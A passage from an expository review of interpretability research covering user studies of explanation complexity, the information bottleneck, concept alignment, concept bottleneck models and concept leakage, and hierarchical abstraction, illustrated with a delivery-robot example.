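Adding new concepts slowed people down the most in both studies. In the follow-up, going from one concept to five added over 20 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added about 10 seconds. Lage and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of repeated conditions from zero. They point out that designers of rule-learning programs have worked to avoid such repetition, and suggest that length and new concepts deserve more attention.

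The exact sizes of these effects are less certain than their order. The effect of a line was about three times as large in the earlier study as in the later one. The comparison between lines and concepts is also not quite even, because participants could skip lines that didn't apply to their alien, but the researchers designed the questions to require every concept. Part of the effect of adding a concept therefore comes from the extra step of reasoning.

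Complexity hardly changed accuracy. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect from any kind of complexity, and Narayanan and colleagues found only small effects, with accuracy falling slightly for longer lists and, in the medicine version, rising slightly with more concepts. The researchers had asked for accuracy first and speed second, so people took more time over hard lists and still got them right. Lage and colleagues expect complexity to cause errors when readers have a time limit. Accuracy depended more on the kind of question than on the size of the list, and people made the most mistakes on counterfactual questions.

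Participants were 8 to 15 seconds slower when the lists used named concepts, and they tended to like those lists less. This surprised both teams, who had predicted that defining a concept once and then using its name would save time, much as well-chosen functions make a program easier to read.

This finding counts against the idea that building explanations from intermediate units makes them easier, but the experiment was a hard test of that idea. Participants had to find and combine two lines when a concept was named, but needed only one in the implicit version. In the follow-up, each named concept appeared only twice after its definition, so naming it saved little repetition. The names could also be arbitrary. In an example from the earlier study, "windy" stood for "checking the news or coughing". By contrast, most readers need no definition of "closer" in the robot's rules. Lage and colleagues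 mention familiarity as a possible factor, and cite work by Schmid and others in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made a program quicker to simulate.

### Showing more of a model

With the alien rules, a longer list also meant a more complicated system. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) changed only what people saw of the system. In four experiments with 3,800 participants, a linear model predicted the prices of New York apartments. Some people saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group saw the model's coefficients (the "clear" versions), and half saw only a black box. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded price on ordinary apartments.

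In the first experiment, 1,250 people looked at 12 apartments. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. A comparison group worked without a model. People with the clear two-feature model predicted its output best, as the researchers had expected. Those with the clear eight-feature model did worst, below even the people who saw no coefficients. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but the second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower apartment prices, gave the same result.

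Being able to predict the model did not help people use it better. They were no more likely to follow the clear two-feature model than the eight-feature black box, although they would have made smaller errors by copying its predictions.

The last apartment tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its predicted price was much too high. Surprisingly, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the bad prediction than people with a black box did, probably because of information overload. When the researchers added a note in the fourth experiment pointing out the odd combination of rooms, the difference between clear and black-box models essentially disappeared. People with clear models also did better at correcting mistakes in the third experiment, where they wrote down their own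 estimates before seeing the model.

The coefficients were completely faithful to the model, so the failure came from how people used them. Reading eight numbers took attention that people needed for the apartment itself. A supervisor reading the robot's table could miss the detour for the same reason.

### Evidence for longer explanations

Other results suggest that an explanation can be too short. Fürnkranz and colleagues showed people 158 pairs of rules, a short one and a long one that covered a similar number of cases, and asked which was more plausible. For example, the short rule might class a mushroom as edible because it smells of anise, while the long one might require broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. Across 1,002 judgements, people did not prefer the shorter rules in any of the four subjects tested. Length made no difference for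 traffic accidents and film ratings. People tended to prefer the longer rules for the quality of life in cities (a rank correlation of 0.20 between extra length and preference) and more strongly for mushrooms (0.37).

Some of this preference came from misreading "and". In everyday language, "friends and colleagues" can mean everyone in either group, but in a rule "and" means that both conditions hold, so each extra condition narrows the rule. When Fürnkranz and colleagues screened for people who understood the logical meaning, the preference disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, at 0.28.

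Long rules may give a better picture of a category than short ones. "It has a trunk" is enough to pick out an elephant among animals, but someone who had never seen an elephant would learn more from a list that also mentioned its size, grey skin, tusks and big ears. Doctors in a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko rejected short rules from a decision tree for a similar reason. They preferred a method that showed the weight of every symptom for and against a diagnosis.

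Whether readers find larger or smaller models easier to understand seems to depend on what they already know about the subject. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an experiment by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), in which 100 students compared models of two datasets. The students rated larger models as easier to understand when the subject was labour agreements, which the researchers expected them to know something about. They rated smaller models as easier when it was fitting contact lenses, which the researchers did not expect them to know about.

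These studies measured what people found convincing or thought they understood. Where researchers tested performance, people usually did better with smaller models. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) found that people answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently with larger models, and Piltaver and colleagues (2016) found that the size of a decision tree clearly affected performance. A preference for long rules is therefore weak evidence that they help. The exception is the music recommender study by Kulesza and colleagues, in which the fullest explanations produced most of the best scores on a test of understanding.

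*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) cites an experiment that varied the length of a language model's explanations. When the model's reasoning was wrong, people detected the error more accurately with medium-length explanations than with shorter or longer ones. A very short explanation may leave out the faulty step, and the step can be hard to find in a very long one.

Another way to save words is to answer a narrower question. A contrastive explanation compares two options and can leave out everything they have in common. For example, answering "why left and not down?" doesn't require explaining the robot's whole errand. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which studies agents programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, found that such explanations were significantly shorter than full ones. In an earlier study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues,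 people given contrastive explanations understood the cars about as well as people given ordinary ones, but were better at assigning responsibility for a collision or near miss.

Faithfulness and compactness can also conflict within one experiment. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes earlier research in which, on some datasets, people understood a system less well when its explanations were more correct. This may be because the more correct explanations were also more complex. To separate the two effects, researchers need to vary an explanation's size while holding its correctness fixed, and vice versa.

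### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck is a mathematical method that treats size and accuracy as separate quantities. It starts with three variables. X is the detailed situation, Z is the group to which an abstraction assigns it, and Y is whatever the reader wants to predict. The method looks for the abstraction with the highest value of

I(Y;Z) − β·I(X;Z)

I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another. I(Y;Z) is the abstraction's informativeness, which measures how much information the group provides about what the reader cares about. I(X;Z) is the abstraction's complexity, the number of bits it retains about the original situation. β is the penalty for each retained bit, so raising it makes the method merge more cases and keep fewer fine distinctions.

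Complexity has the formula

I(X;Z) = Σ p(x)·p(z|x)·log₂[p(z|x) / p(z)]

where the sum runs over all situations x and groups z. Each of the robot's states belongs to exactly one group, so p(z|x) is 1 for that group. With two equal groups p(z) is 1/2, and the formula gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. With every state in a group of its own, p(z) is 1/50 and the result is the 5.6 bits of the full table.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the robot works in four zones, A to D, and spends equal time in each. People block its path on 90% of its visits to zone A, 70% to B, 30% to C and 10% to D. X is the zone, and Y is whether someone blocks the robot.

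| Grouping | Complexity (bits) | Informativeness (bits) | Score at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every zone separate | 2 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| A with B, C with D | 1 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| A with D, B with C | 1 | 0 | −0.10 |
| All zones together | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Merging A with B and C with D halves the complexity and loses only a seventh of the information, so it has the best score. If β, the penalty per bit of complexity, were below about 0.05, keeping all four zones separate would score better. If β were above about 0.28, the penalty would exceed the information that even the best pairing keeps. A short explanation can also be uninformative. Pairing A with D is as simple as pairing A with B, but it gives no information about whether people will block the robot, because they do so half the time in both of the resulting groups.

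What counts as faithful depends on the choice of Y. If Y is whether the robot is fetching, delivering or turning away, then putting the centre state into a group of its own adds just 0.12 bits to both informativeness and complexity, since it is one state in 50. The supervisor cares about that state far out of proportion to its frequency, but the method doesn't account for this unless someone builds it into Y, for instance by making Y the time each step wastes.

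When Y is a number, researchers often replace informativeness with distortion, the error made when Y is predicted from the group alone:

D = average of (Ŷ(Z) − Y)²

Here Ŷ(Z) is the group's mean, which is the best single prediction for the group. Merging two squares worth 1.0 and 0.8 points gives a prediction of 0.9 and a distortion of only 0.01. Merging squares worth 1 and −1 gives a prediction of 0 and a distortion of 1.

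This trade-off may resemble one that people make in language. "Crimson" gives more information about a colour than "red" does, and a language with more colour words lets a listener reconstruct the colour more exactly. Research on many languages has found that their words for colours, relatives and other subjects are nearly as informative as possible for their level of complexity.

### Testing the trade-off on people

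Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, tested whether an explanation's distortion and complexity predict how people respond to it. They explained agents' reward functions and expected understanding to fall as distortion rose, and mental workload to rise with complexity.

In their grid task, each square of a 5-by-5 grid had a value between −1 and +1, and the aim was to walk from a start to a goal while collecting as much value as possible. On the "Manhattan" grid, one square was worth +1 and the values fell steadily with the number of steps from it. On the random grid, neighbouring squares had unrelated values. Participants saw a heat map rather than the exact values, and the researchers had merged its squares into one to eight regions.

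In the colour task, the reward depended on how much blue a colour contained. In one version it rose smoothly with the amount of blue, and in the other it jumped between eight levels. Participants saw a heat map of merged colours, then planned a path through a separate grid to collect the most valuable colour samples.

Sanneman and colleagues varied complexity and distortion separately by optimising some of the abstractions for misleading targets. A standard program produced groupings at five levels of complexity that were as informative as possible about the true reward. The researchers then ran it again as if the reward were a square's horizontal or vertical position. The horizontal version divided the grid into vertical strips, which retained as many bits as a good grouping but merged squares of very different value. For the colours, one misleading target was the amount of red. Three targets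 at five levels gave 15 abstractions for each reward function.

They measured understanding in two ways. In the ranking test, participants put features in order of value, and the score was the overlap between their pairwise comparisons and the true ones. In the path test, participants drew the best route they could find, and the score was

1 − (R(best) − R(participant)) / (R(best) − R(worst))

where R is the total reward of a route. If the best route earns 4 points, the worst earns −2 and a participant's route earns 1, the score is 0.5. Workload came from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire with six questions about how demanding a task was.

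Fifty-one people completed the grid survey and 47 completed the colour survey. The researchers excluded six people from the grid survey and two from the colour survey for failed attention checks or incomplete answers, leaving 45 in each. The table shows rank correlations, where −1 or 1 would be a perfect relationship.

| Reward function | Ranking score and distortion | Path score and distortion | Workload and complexity |
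|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Manhattan grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Smooth colours | −0.47 | weak, not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Stepped colours | −0.40 | weak, not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

On both grids, both measures of understanding fell clearly as distortion rose. Workload rose with complexity on the random grid, but the trend on the Manhattan grid was too weak to rule out chance. When Sanneman and colleagues pooled the two grids and allowed for differences in how much workload people report, all the expected relationships were significant. Each additional bit of complexity added about 34 points to a workload score that started near 80, and raising distortion from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the expected path score from 0.80 to 0.58.

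The colour task reproduced only part of this. Ranking scores still fell with distortion, though less steeply, and workload still rose with complexity once the researchers pooled the two colour functions. The path result did not replicate, even in the pooled data (p = 0.12). Sanneman and colleagues suggest this was partly because some people found the best path by guessing, even with a useless map. They also point out that the heat map in the grid task covered the squares people had to cross, whereas in the colour task people had to apply what they learned from one picture to another. Low distortion is evidently not enough if the reader has trouble applying the abstraction.

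The path scores deserve more weight than the ranking scores. When a map merges squares of different value, people can't use it to rank those squares, so the test almost guarantees a strong correlation between distortion and ranking scores. Finding a good route takes further reasoning, and the correlations between distortion and path scores were lower. The samples were also small, with about three people for each abstraction on each reward function.

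In principle, a designer could use the results to choose the highest workload a reader will tolerate, convert it into a number of bits, and find the abstraction with the least distortion at that size. But Sanneman and colleagues note that their method needs the true reward function, that the exact calculation may not scale to larger problems, and that below some level of complexity a simpler explanation might become harder to interpret.

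The number of bits also doesn't reflect whether a reader can describe a group. Dividing a 5-by-5 grid into its five columns retains 2.3 bits, and so does dividing it into five scattered patches of five squares. A person can remember "the second column from the left" as one item, but may have to remember a scattered patch square by square. This may be one reason workload rose more clearly on the random grid, where squares of similar value had no particular shape, than on the Manhattan grid, where they formed bands around a single point.

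## Fit with the concepts people already have

A short and accurate description is still unreadable if its terms match nothing the reader can name. Suppose the delivery robot now has a battery and carries parcels of different weights. It goes to its charger whenever the charge falls below 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. Its network doesn't store the charge b and the weight w (in kilograms) separately, but as two mixtures:

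u = b + w

v = b − w

In these terms, the charging rule is "go to the charger if u + v is below 6". This is exactly equivalent to the original rule, because u + v always equals 2b, and it is about as short. But neither u nor v means anything to the supervisor. If u is 8, the robot might have a charge of 2 and a 6 kg parcel, or a charge of 7 and a 1 kg parcel, and it needs the charger only in the first case.

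Mixtures are sometimes easier to understand than their parts. If the drop-off is at column 1, row 1, then column + row − 2 is the number of steps to it, which most people would find more natural than two coordinates. Concept alignment, where each element of the representation corresponds to one concept the reader already has, is the important property.

### The name-transfer game

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) formally defined this idea in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*. They were dissatisfied with explanations made of raw inputs, such as heat maps, because a viewer who sees a red sports car highlighted can't tell whether the model responded to "car", "red" or "sporty".

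In their framework, a machine and a person observe the same world. Hidden causes produce an observation, such as a photograph. The machine converts the photograph into its own variables, while the person describes it in their own vocabulary, using concepts such as colour and shape. These concepts need not match the hidden causes. For example, biological processes make an apple look ripe, but most people know little about them and judge ripeness by how red the apple is. A machine could therefore recover the true causes perfectly and still use variables that a particular person can't understand.

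To find out what the machine's variables mean, the person plays a game. They have a knob for each of their own concepts and a display of the machine's variables. They turn one knob at a time, for example making the object larger, and watch the display. If they can work out which variable responds to "size", they give it that name. Marconato and colleagues set two conditions for this to work:

1. Each machine variable depends on only one of the person's concepts. As long as that concept stays fixed, the variable does not change, whatever happens to the others.
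2. The variable follows its concept in a simple way. Its average value either always rises or always falls as the concept increases.

Machine variable j must have the form mⱼ = μⱼ(h, noise), where h is a single human concept and μⱼ, on average, only rises or only falls as h increases.

Researchers had long pursued a related property, disentanglement, in which each variable captures one independent factor. Marconato and colleagues prove that disentanglement is equivalent to the first condition alone, so concept alignment is stricter. The table shows the difference for three possible variables in the robot's network.

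| Variable | Value at charge 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Disentangled? | Aligned with "charge"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × charge | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | yes | yes |
| Scrambled charge | 30, 10, 50, 20, 40 | yes | no |
| Charge + weight | depends on the weight | no | no |

The second variable contains nothing but the charge, yet a supervisor who watched it jump about would struggle to say what it measured.

Real concepts are often less tidy than this, so Marconato and colleagues also define alignment for blocks of variables. A machine might store an object's position as a distance and an angle, while a person thinks of left–right and up–down. The two pairs can still match as blocks if the person can anticipate how one pair changes with the other. Concepts can also affect each other. Heating metal changes its colour, so someone who turned up the machine's "temperature" variable would expect its colour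 variable to change too. There are ways to measure alignment when concepts are independent, but Marconato and colleagues know of none for concepts that affect each other.

Alignment and faithfulness are separate properties, because an explanation can use familiar concepts and still misdescribe the network, or describe it correctly in terms nobody knows. Alignment does not guarantee understanding either, since a reader may be inattentive or overloaded. Alignment also does not have to be perfect. For example, if a model classifies apples as ripe or unripe, its concept of "red" has to match the reader's, but its concept of "blue" hardly matters.

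### Concept bottleneck models

One way to get aligned variables is to train a network to use them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into two parts. The first part, g, predicts a set of named concepts from the input x, and the second, f, predicts the answer from those concepts alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

For photographs of birds, the model used 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, to predict which of 200 species was shown. For knee x-rays, it used ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to predict the severity of arthritis. A radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can correct that concept and see how the prediction changes.

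Using named concepts reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. Koh and colleagues' best version trained both parts together, minimising the error in the answer plus a weight λ times the error in the concepts. Its typical error in grading x-rays was 0.418 grades, slightly better than a standard network's 0.441. It misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for a standard network, and got only 3.1% of the bird attributes wrong.

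### Concept leakage

A high score for concept accuracy doesn't prove that a variable contains only the concept on its label. Suppose the robot's network has a bottleneck with one variable, labelled "heavy parcel", and must use it to decide whether to recharge. Weight has no bearing on that decision, but training might produce these values:

| | Battery full | Battery low |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy parcel | 0.99 | 0.91 |
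| Light parcel | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The variable correctly indicates whether the parcel is heavy every time it is rounded to 0 or 1. Its unrounded values also reveal the battery's charge, so the second part of the network can make perfect charging decisions. This is concept leakage, in which a variable labelled with one concept carries information about others. The label would lead a supervisor to think that the parcel's weight determines when the robot recharges. Correcting the variable could also do harm. If the supervisor changed 0.91 to 1 to confirm that the parcel was heavy, the network would probably act as if the battery were full.

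Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, produced leakage in an experiment with handwritten digits. Their two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the task was to say whether a digit was odd or even. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and could not help with the task. A second network given the predicted probabilities of the two concepts should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The predicted probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how much it looks like one, so it also contains information about the shapes of digits that aren't 4s. Leakage occurred even though Mahinpei and colleagues had finished training the concept network before they introduced the odd-or-even task.

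They also tried giving the model a spare, unlabelled variable to hold missing information, and forcing its variables to be uncorrelated. Leakage persisted in both cases. In one test with three independent concepts, they left one concept out of the training labels and tried to predict it from the variables for the other two. Each variable scored about 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In these experiments, one of the labelled concepts also seemed more important to the answer than it was.

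Detecting leakage requires comparing a predicted concept with the true one. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much more information the predicted concept ĉ gives about the answer y than the true concept c does:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ;y) − I(c;y)] / H(y))

I is mutual information, as in the information bottleneck, and H(y) is the number of bits needed to specify the answer. If the robot's battery is low half the time, regardless of the parcel, the true weight gives 0 bits about whether to recharge. The leaky variable gives 1 bit, which is all of H(y), so the score is 1, the maximum. A second score measures leakage between pairs of concepts.

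Another check is to replace every predicted concept with its true value and see whether the model gets worse. Parisini and colleagues describe two models that both identified every concept and every answer correctly in a set of artificial images. When the true concepts were inserted, one model lost no accuracy, while the other's accuracy fell 67 percentage points below what the true concepts allowed. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and such losses ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

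Other researchers look for surplus accuracy. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy beyond what the best possible predictor could achieve using the true concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares predictors trained on the predicted concepts with predictors trained on the true ones. In one of its examples, a variable labelled "young" encodes the name of a basketball team.

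Leakage often arises because the named concepts are not enough for the task. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so a variable labelled "tumour grade" may also encode clues about spread. A doctor who then corrected the grade could change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

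*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage may be too inaccurate to use. In a test with only 22 of the bird attributes, a model without leakage identified 48% of the birds. A model with 500 extra unlabelled variables identified 73% and predicted the named concepts about equally well. Its training penalised wrong answers given after the true concepts had replaced its predicted ones. On average, 4.3 of the five variables with the most weight for each species were the same in both models.

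The argument is persuasive for this design because the extra information is stored separately. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign only if the part of a variable that represents the concept can be separated from the rest. A reader then knows that the explanation is partial, whereas the robot's "heavy parcel" variable gives a false explanation. But the overlap in the top five weights is little evidence about the other variables, which together must account for most of the 26-point gain.

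### Testing people on learned dimensions

The scores above compare variables with labels, but none requires people to use the variables. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) devised a task much like the name-transfer game, except that people controlled the machine's variables. Participants saw a starting image, a target image and a slider for each variable. They had to move the sliders until the two images matched closely, and could skip a question after trying for 30 seconds.

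Ross and colleagues compared three models on images of simple shapes and on curves made by adding a wave to a straight line. The first model had sliders for the true factors, such as size, rotation and position. The second was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it, but isn't trained to make those numbers meaningful. The third was a variational autoencoder, which has an added constraint that tends to separate the factors. Fifteen people tried all three models on the shapes, and another 15 tried them on the curves.

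| Model | Shapes: questions solved | Shapes: disentanglement score | Curves: questions solved | Curves: disentanglement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True factors | 75% | 1.00 | 83% | 1.00 |
| Variational autoencoder | 51% | 0.40 | 63% | 0.40 |
| Autoencoder | 15% | 0.14 | 34% | 0.21 |

People could have succeeded by trial and error, and some tried this when the sliders made no sense to them. Trial and error would be easier with a model that can produce fewer images, but people did best with the true-factor model, which could produce every curve exactly. Participants who thought aloud also described its sliders correctly, one almost immediately.

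For handwritten digits, where nobody knows the true factors, the best model had learned partly from labels and had a separate control for choosing the digit. People solved 73% of the questions with it, against 38% with the autoencoder. With ten variables instead of five, the figures were 71% and 35%. The real gap is probably wider, because Ross and colleagues excluded participants who solved no questions, and they kept only 42% of those who tried the ten-variable autoencoder. In a separate study with ten students, only about a fifth could name any of the autoencoder's variables, while all could name at least one in the partly labelled model. One student understood what some variables in a third model did but said there was "not an agreed upon word for it", so people can evidently have a concept without having a name for it.

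A simpler test gave misleading results. Participants saw an image and, using examples, said whether one variable was low, medium or high. On the curves, they were right more often with the autoencoder (81%) than with the true factors (65%). They were matching pictures by eye without working out what the variable meant, and some of the true factors were hard to judge this way, since a wave shifted by almost a full cycle looks the same as one that has hardly moved.

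### Is there a general definition?

Marconato and colleagues argue that interpretability is subjective. A doctor may need an explanation to use the word "intraepithelial", which would mean nothing to a patient. Concept labels from a public dataset reflect the vocabulary of the people who wrote them, so a good score against those labels doesn't show that a particular reader will understand the representation. Murphy (2023) goes further, claiming that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will. On this view, no general list of criteria can establish that a representation is understandable until someone specifies the audience.

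Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, quote Murphy's claim and offer a general definition anyway. A model m is interpretable to a user if, for every input x,

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

τ translates the model's terms into the user's, and h is the user's own way of reasoning. The left side is the model's answer translated into the user's terms, and the right side is the answer the user works out from the translated input. If the two sides agree for only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable.

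A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, too many to check, but if ten yes-or-no concepts contain everything relevant to the answer, there are only 1,024 cases to check. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) include this idea in a list of four conditions for interpretability: the user can predict the model's outputs, the model keeps only the information the task needs, its concepts mean what the user's concepts mean, and its structure is one the user can reason about. They suggest that these conditions are enough, and treat compactness as a means of meeting the second.

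The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The general definition includes the user as h, and the 2025 paper states that interpretability is relative to a user. Marconato and colleagues also give a general definition, into which one inserts a particular person's vocabulary. A general list can therefore specify what to test, but the result for a doctor may not hold for a patient. The general approach is weak in that it takes h as given. Nobody can write down how a particular radiologist reasons, so applying the definition still requires experiments with radiologists.

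### The natural abstraction hypothesis

If people and machines tended to form the same concepts, differences between audiences would matter less. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that sufficiently capable learners arrive at similar abstractions because the world makes some of them more useful than others. For example, the temperature in one part of a room has a predictable effect on the far side, while the path of a single air molecule has almost none, so any learner that has to make predictions about rooms has a reason to form a concept like temperature. If the hypothesis is true, engineers should often find human concepts in a capable network without having trained it to use them.

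There is some evidence for this. In Ross and colleagues' study, the variational autoencoder had no labels for the curves, but one participant quickly found a slider for slope and another for height. Koh and colleagues could partly recover the bird attributes from a standard network that had never been trained on them, though with an error rate of 9.3%, about three times that of the bottleneck models. Huh and colleagues reported in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as vision and language models become more capable, they represent the same things in increasingly similar ways.

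One theoretical objection is that training for accuracy alone doesn't guarantee interpretable variables. Marconato and colleagues cite proofs that a flexible enough network can be equally accurate with interpretable or uninterpretable ones. In the handwritten digit results, for example, the plain autoencoder rebuilt the digits more accurately than the variational or partly labelled models, but people found its variables the hardest to understand. These networks were small, however, and the hypothesis concerns capable ones. Another objection is that human concepts also depend on human senses and needs, as "red" does when applied to apples, so a machine with other sensors or goals may find other distinctions more useful.

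Similarity between networks is also limited evidence that their variables match the concepts people have. Such comparisons often test whether two networks place the same items close together. A network that used the robot's u and v would match one that used charge and weight perfectly on this test. Switching from charge and weight to u and v multiplies the distance between any two situations by √2, so every situation keeps the same nearest neighbours. Yet a supervisor could name the variables in the second network and not in the first, where someone would still have to find the combinations of u and v that correspond to charge and weight.

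## Hierarchy and the argument that it reconciles brevity with accuracy

A description in familiar words can still be too long to take in. The delivery robot's table has 50 rows even if every entry is in plain English, and the two-rule summary is short only because it omits the detour. Arranging the description in levels might avoid the choice between a long description and an incomplete one. A reader would start with a few units and look inside one only when a question required it, so no single level would need to be both brief and complete.

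### Kinds, parts and goals

People use the word "hierarchy" for three different relations. A heavy parcel is a kind of parcel, a wheel is a part of a robot, and fetching the parcel is a subgoal of delivering it. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) defines a hierarchy broadly as a system of interrelated subsystems, each of which is itself a hierarchy, down to some lowest level. The choice of lowest level depends partly on convenience. An astronomer may treat a star as one unit, while a nuclear physicist treats an atom as a complex system.

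These relations support different conclusions. Tversky and Hemenway, in *Objects, parts, and categories*, contrast taxonomies, which organise things by kind, with partonomies, which organise them by part. A taxonomy lets people reason from a larger set to the sets inside it, so anything true of all parcels is true of heavy ones. This fails for parts, since a wheel doesn't weigh 40 kg just because the robot does. Partonomies are instead useful for connecting what a thing does with the components that do it.

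Goals also determine when an activity is complete. *Age Differences in the Perception of Goal Structure in Everyday Activity* (Kurby and Zacks, 2019) gives the example of collecting the dishes after dinner, which isn't complete until someone picks up the last one. Some actions also matter more to a goal than others. Pouring the milk achieves the goal of getting milk onto the cereal, whereas taking the cap off the bottle only prepares for it.

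Descriptions of agents often mix these relations. In the robot's two rules, "with the parcel" describes a kind of state, and "move closer to the drop-off and put it down" describes a goal. An engineer would check the grouping of states by asking whether the rule holds for every state in the group, and would check the goals by asking whether completing both errands amounts to a delivery.

### Measuring a hierarchy

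The simplest measures of a hierarchy are depth, the number of levels, and branching, the number of units into which each unit divides. Simon calls branching the "span" and describes a hierarchy with a very wide span as flat. A diamond is flat because it divides directly into an enormous number of carbon atoms. One robot delivery has three levels: the delivery, its errands and their actions. It divides into an outward errand with nine actions and a return errand with 11.

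Depth and branching determine how much a reader must look at. If every unit divides into four, three levels down there are 64 units, but a reader who follows one path sees only 12, four at a time. The complete description contains 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 units, so it is longer than a flat list of the 64. A hierarchy makes the whole description shorter only if its parts repeat. Simon's example is a grid of 64 letters that can be written in 35 symbols because it consists of a few recurring blocks. If every block were different, the same method would take 105 symbols.

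Separation measures how weakly the groups at one level affect each other. Simon imagines a perfectly insulated building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. In his illustrative figures, heat flows between neighbouring cubicles at a rate of 100 within a room, but no more than 2 through a wall into another room. He calls such a system nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behaviour. Within hours, the cubicles in each room reach about the same temperature, and after that one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the building behaves.

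For an agent, we can count the actions that cross from one group of states to another. Only two of the robot's 20 actions, picking up and putting down, cross between "without the parcel" and "with the parcel". If we grouped the states by column instead, at least eight would cross.

The levels of a hierarchy should also agree with each other. Let φ be the abstraction that assigns each state s to a group, let T(s) be the state that the system reaches after a stretch of detailed steps, and let F be the high-level step from one group to the next. The consistency condition is that, for every state s,

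φ(T(s)) = F(φ(s))

Taking the detailed steps and then abstracting must lead to the same group as abstracting first and then taking one high-level step. This condition has the same form as Barbiero and colleagues' general definition of interpretability. In Simon's building, it holds approximately once the temperature within each room has evened out. Before that, a room's average temperature isn't enough to predict what happens next, because heat flow depends on which cubicles are warm.

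For the robot, φ records whether it has the parcel, T follows the policy until that changes, and F swaps the two groups. The condition holds in all 50 states, even at the centre, where the robot turns away while carrying the parcel but eventually reaches the drop-off and puts the parcel down. Grouping states by column fails the test. From column 3, the robot next enters column 4 if it is fetching the parcel, but normally column 2 if it is bringing it back, so no single high-level step is right for both.

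Whether the levels agree depends on what the top level predicts. Suppose it also predicts how long each errand takes, by assuming that the robot always moves closer to its target. It then predicts nine actions for the return errand, but the robot takes 11. The hierarchy still correctly predicts where the robot ends up, but not how long the errand takes, which is what the supervisor wants to know.

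### Learning kinds and subkinds

Researchers can also train a network to arrange its concepts in levels. In *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) started with a concept embedding model, which is similar to a concept bottleneck but represents each named concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number. They argued that the list for a concept such as "contains vegetables" may already include information about onions and carrots, even if nobody has labelled the pictures for these.

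Their method, Concept Splitting, collects the lists for all training images in which the model detects the concept. It then uses a sparse autoencoder to look for patterns in them. This is a network that rebuilds each list from a few features chosen out of a large set. Each feature becomes a candidate sub-concept, and the images that activate it become its labelled examples. Finally, the researchers train a new hierarchical concept embedding model on both levels of concept. It calculates the probability of each parent concept from the probabilities of its sub-concepts. If a user confirms that a picture contains onions, the model also marks it as containing vegetables.

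The table compares the result with a flat concept embedding model and with a control that had the hierarchical design but no sub-concept labels. For the sub-concept scores, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Images | Sub-concept score | Sub-concept score, control | Task accuracy, hierarchical | Task accuracy, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.93 | 0.86 | 92% | 92% |
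| Shapes | 0.93 | 0.88 | 87% | 89% |
| Birds | 0.85 | 0.81 | 74% | 76% |
| Animals | 0.88 | 0.73 | 98% | 98% |
| Kitchens | 0.88 | 0.75 | 65% | 66% |

The extra level therefore reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points. The sub-concept scores are harder to interpret because Hill and colleagues left out every candidate that didn't match a concept on a list they had prepared. The scores don't show how many of the excluded candidates meant anything to people.

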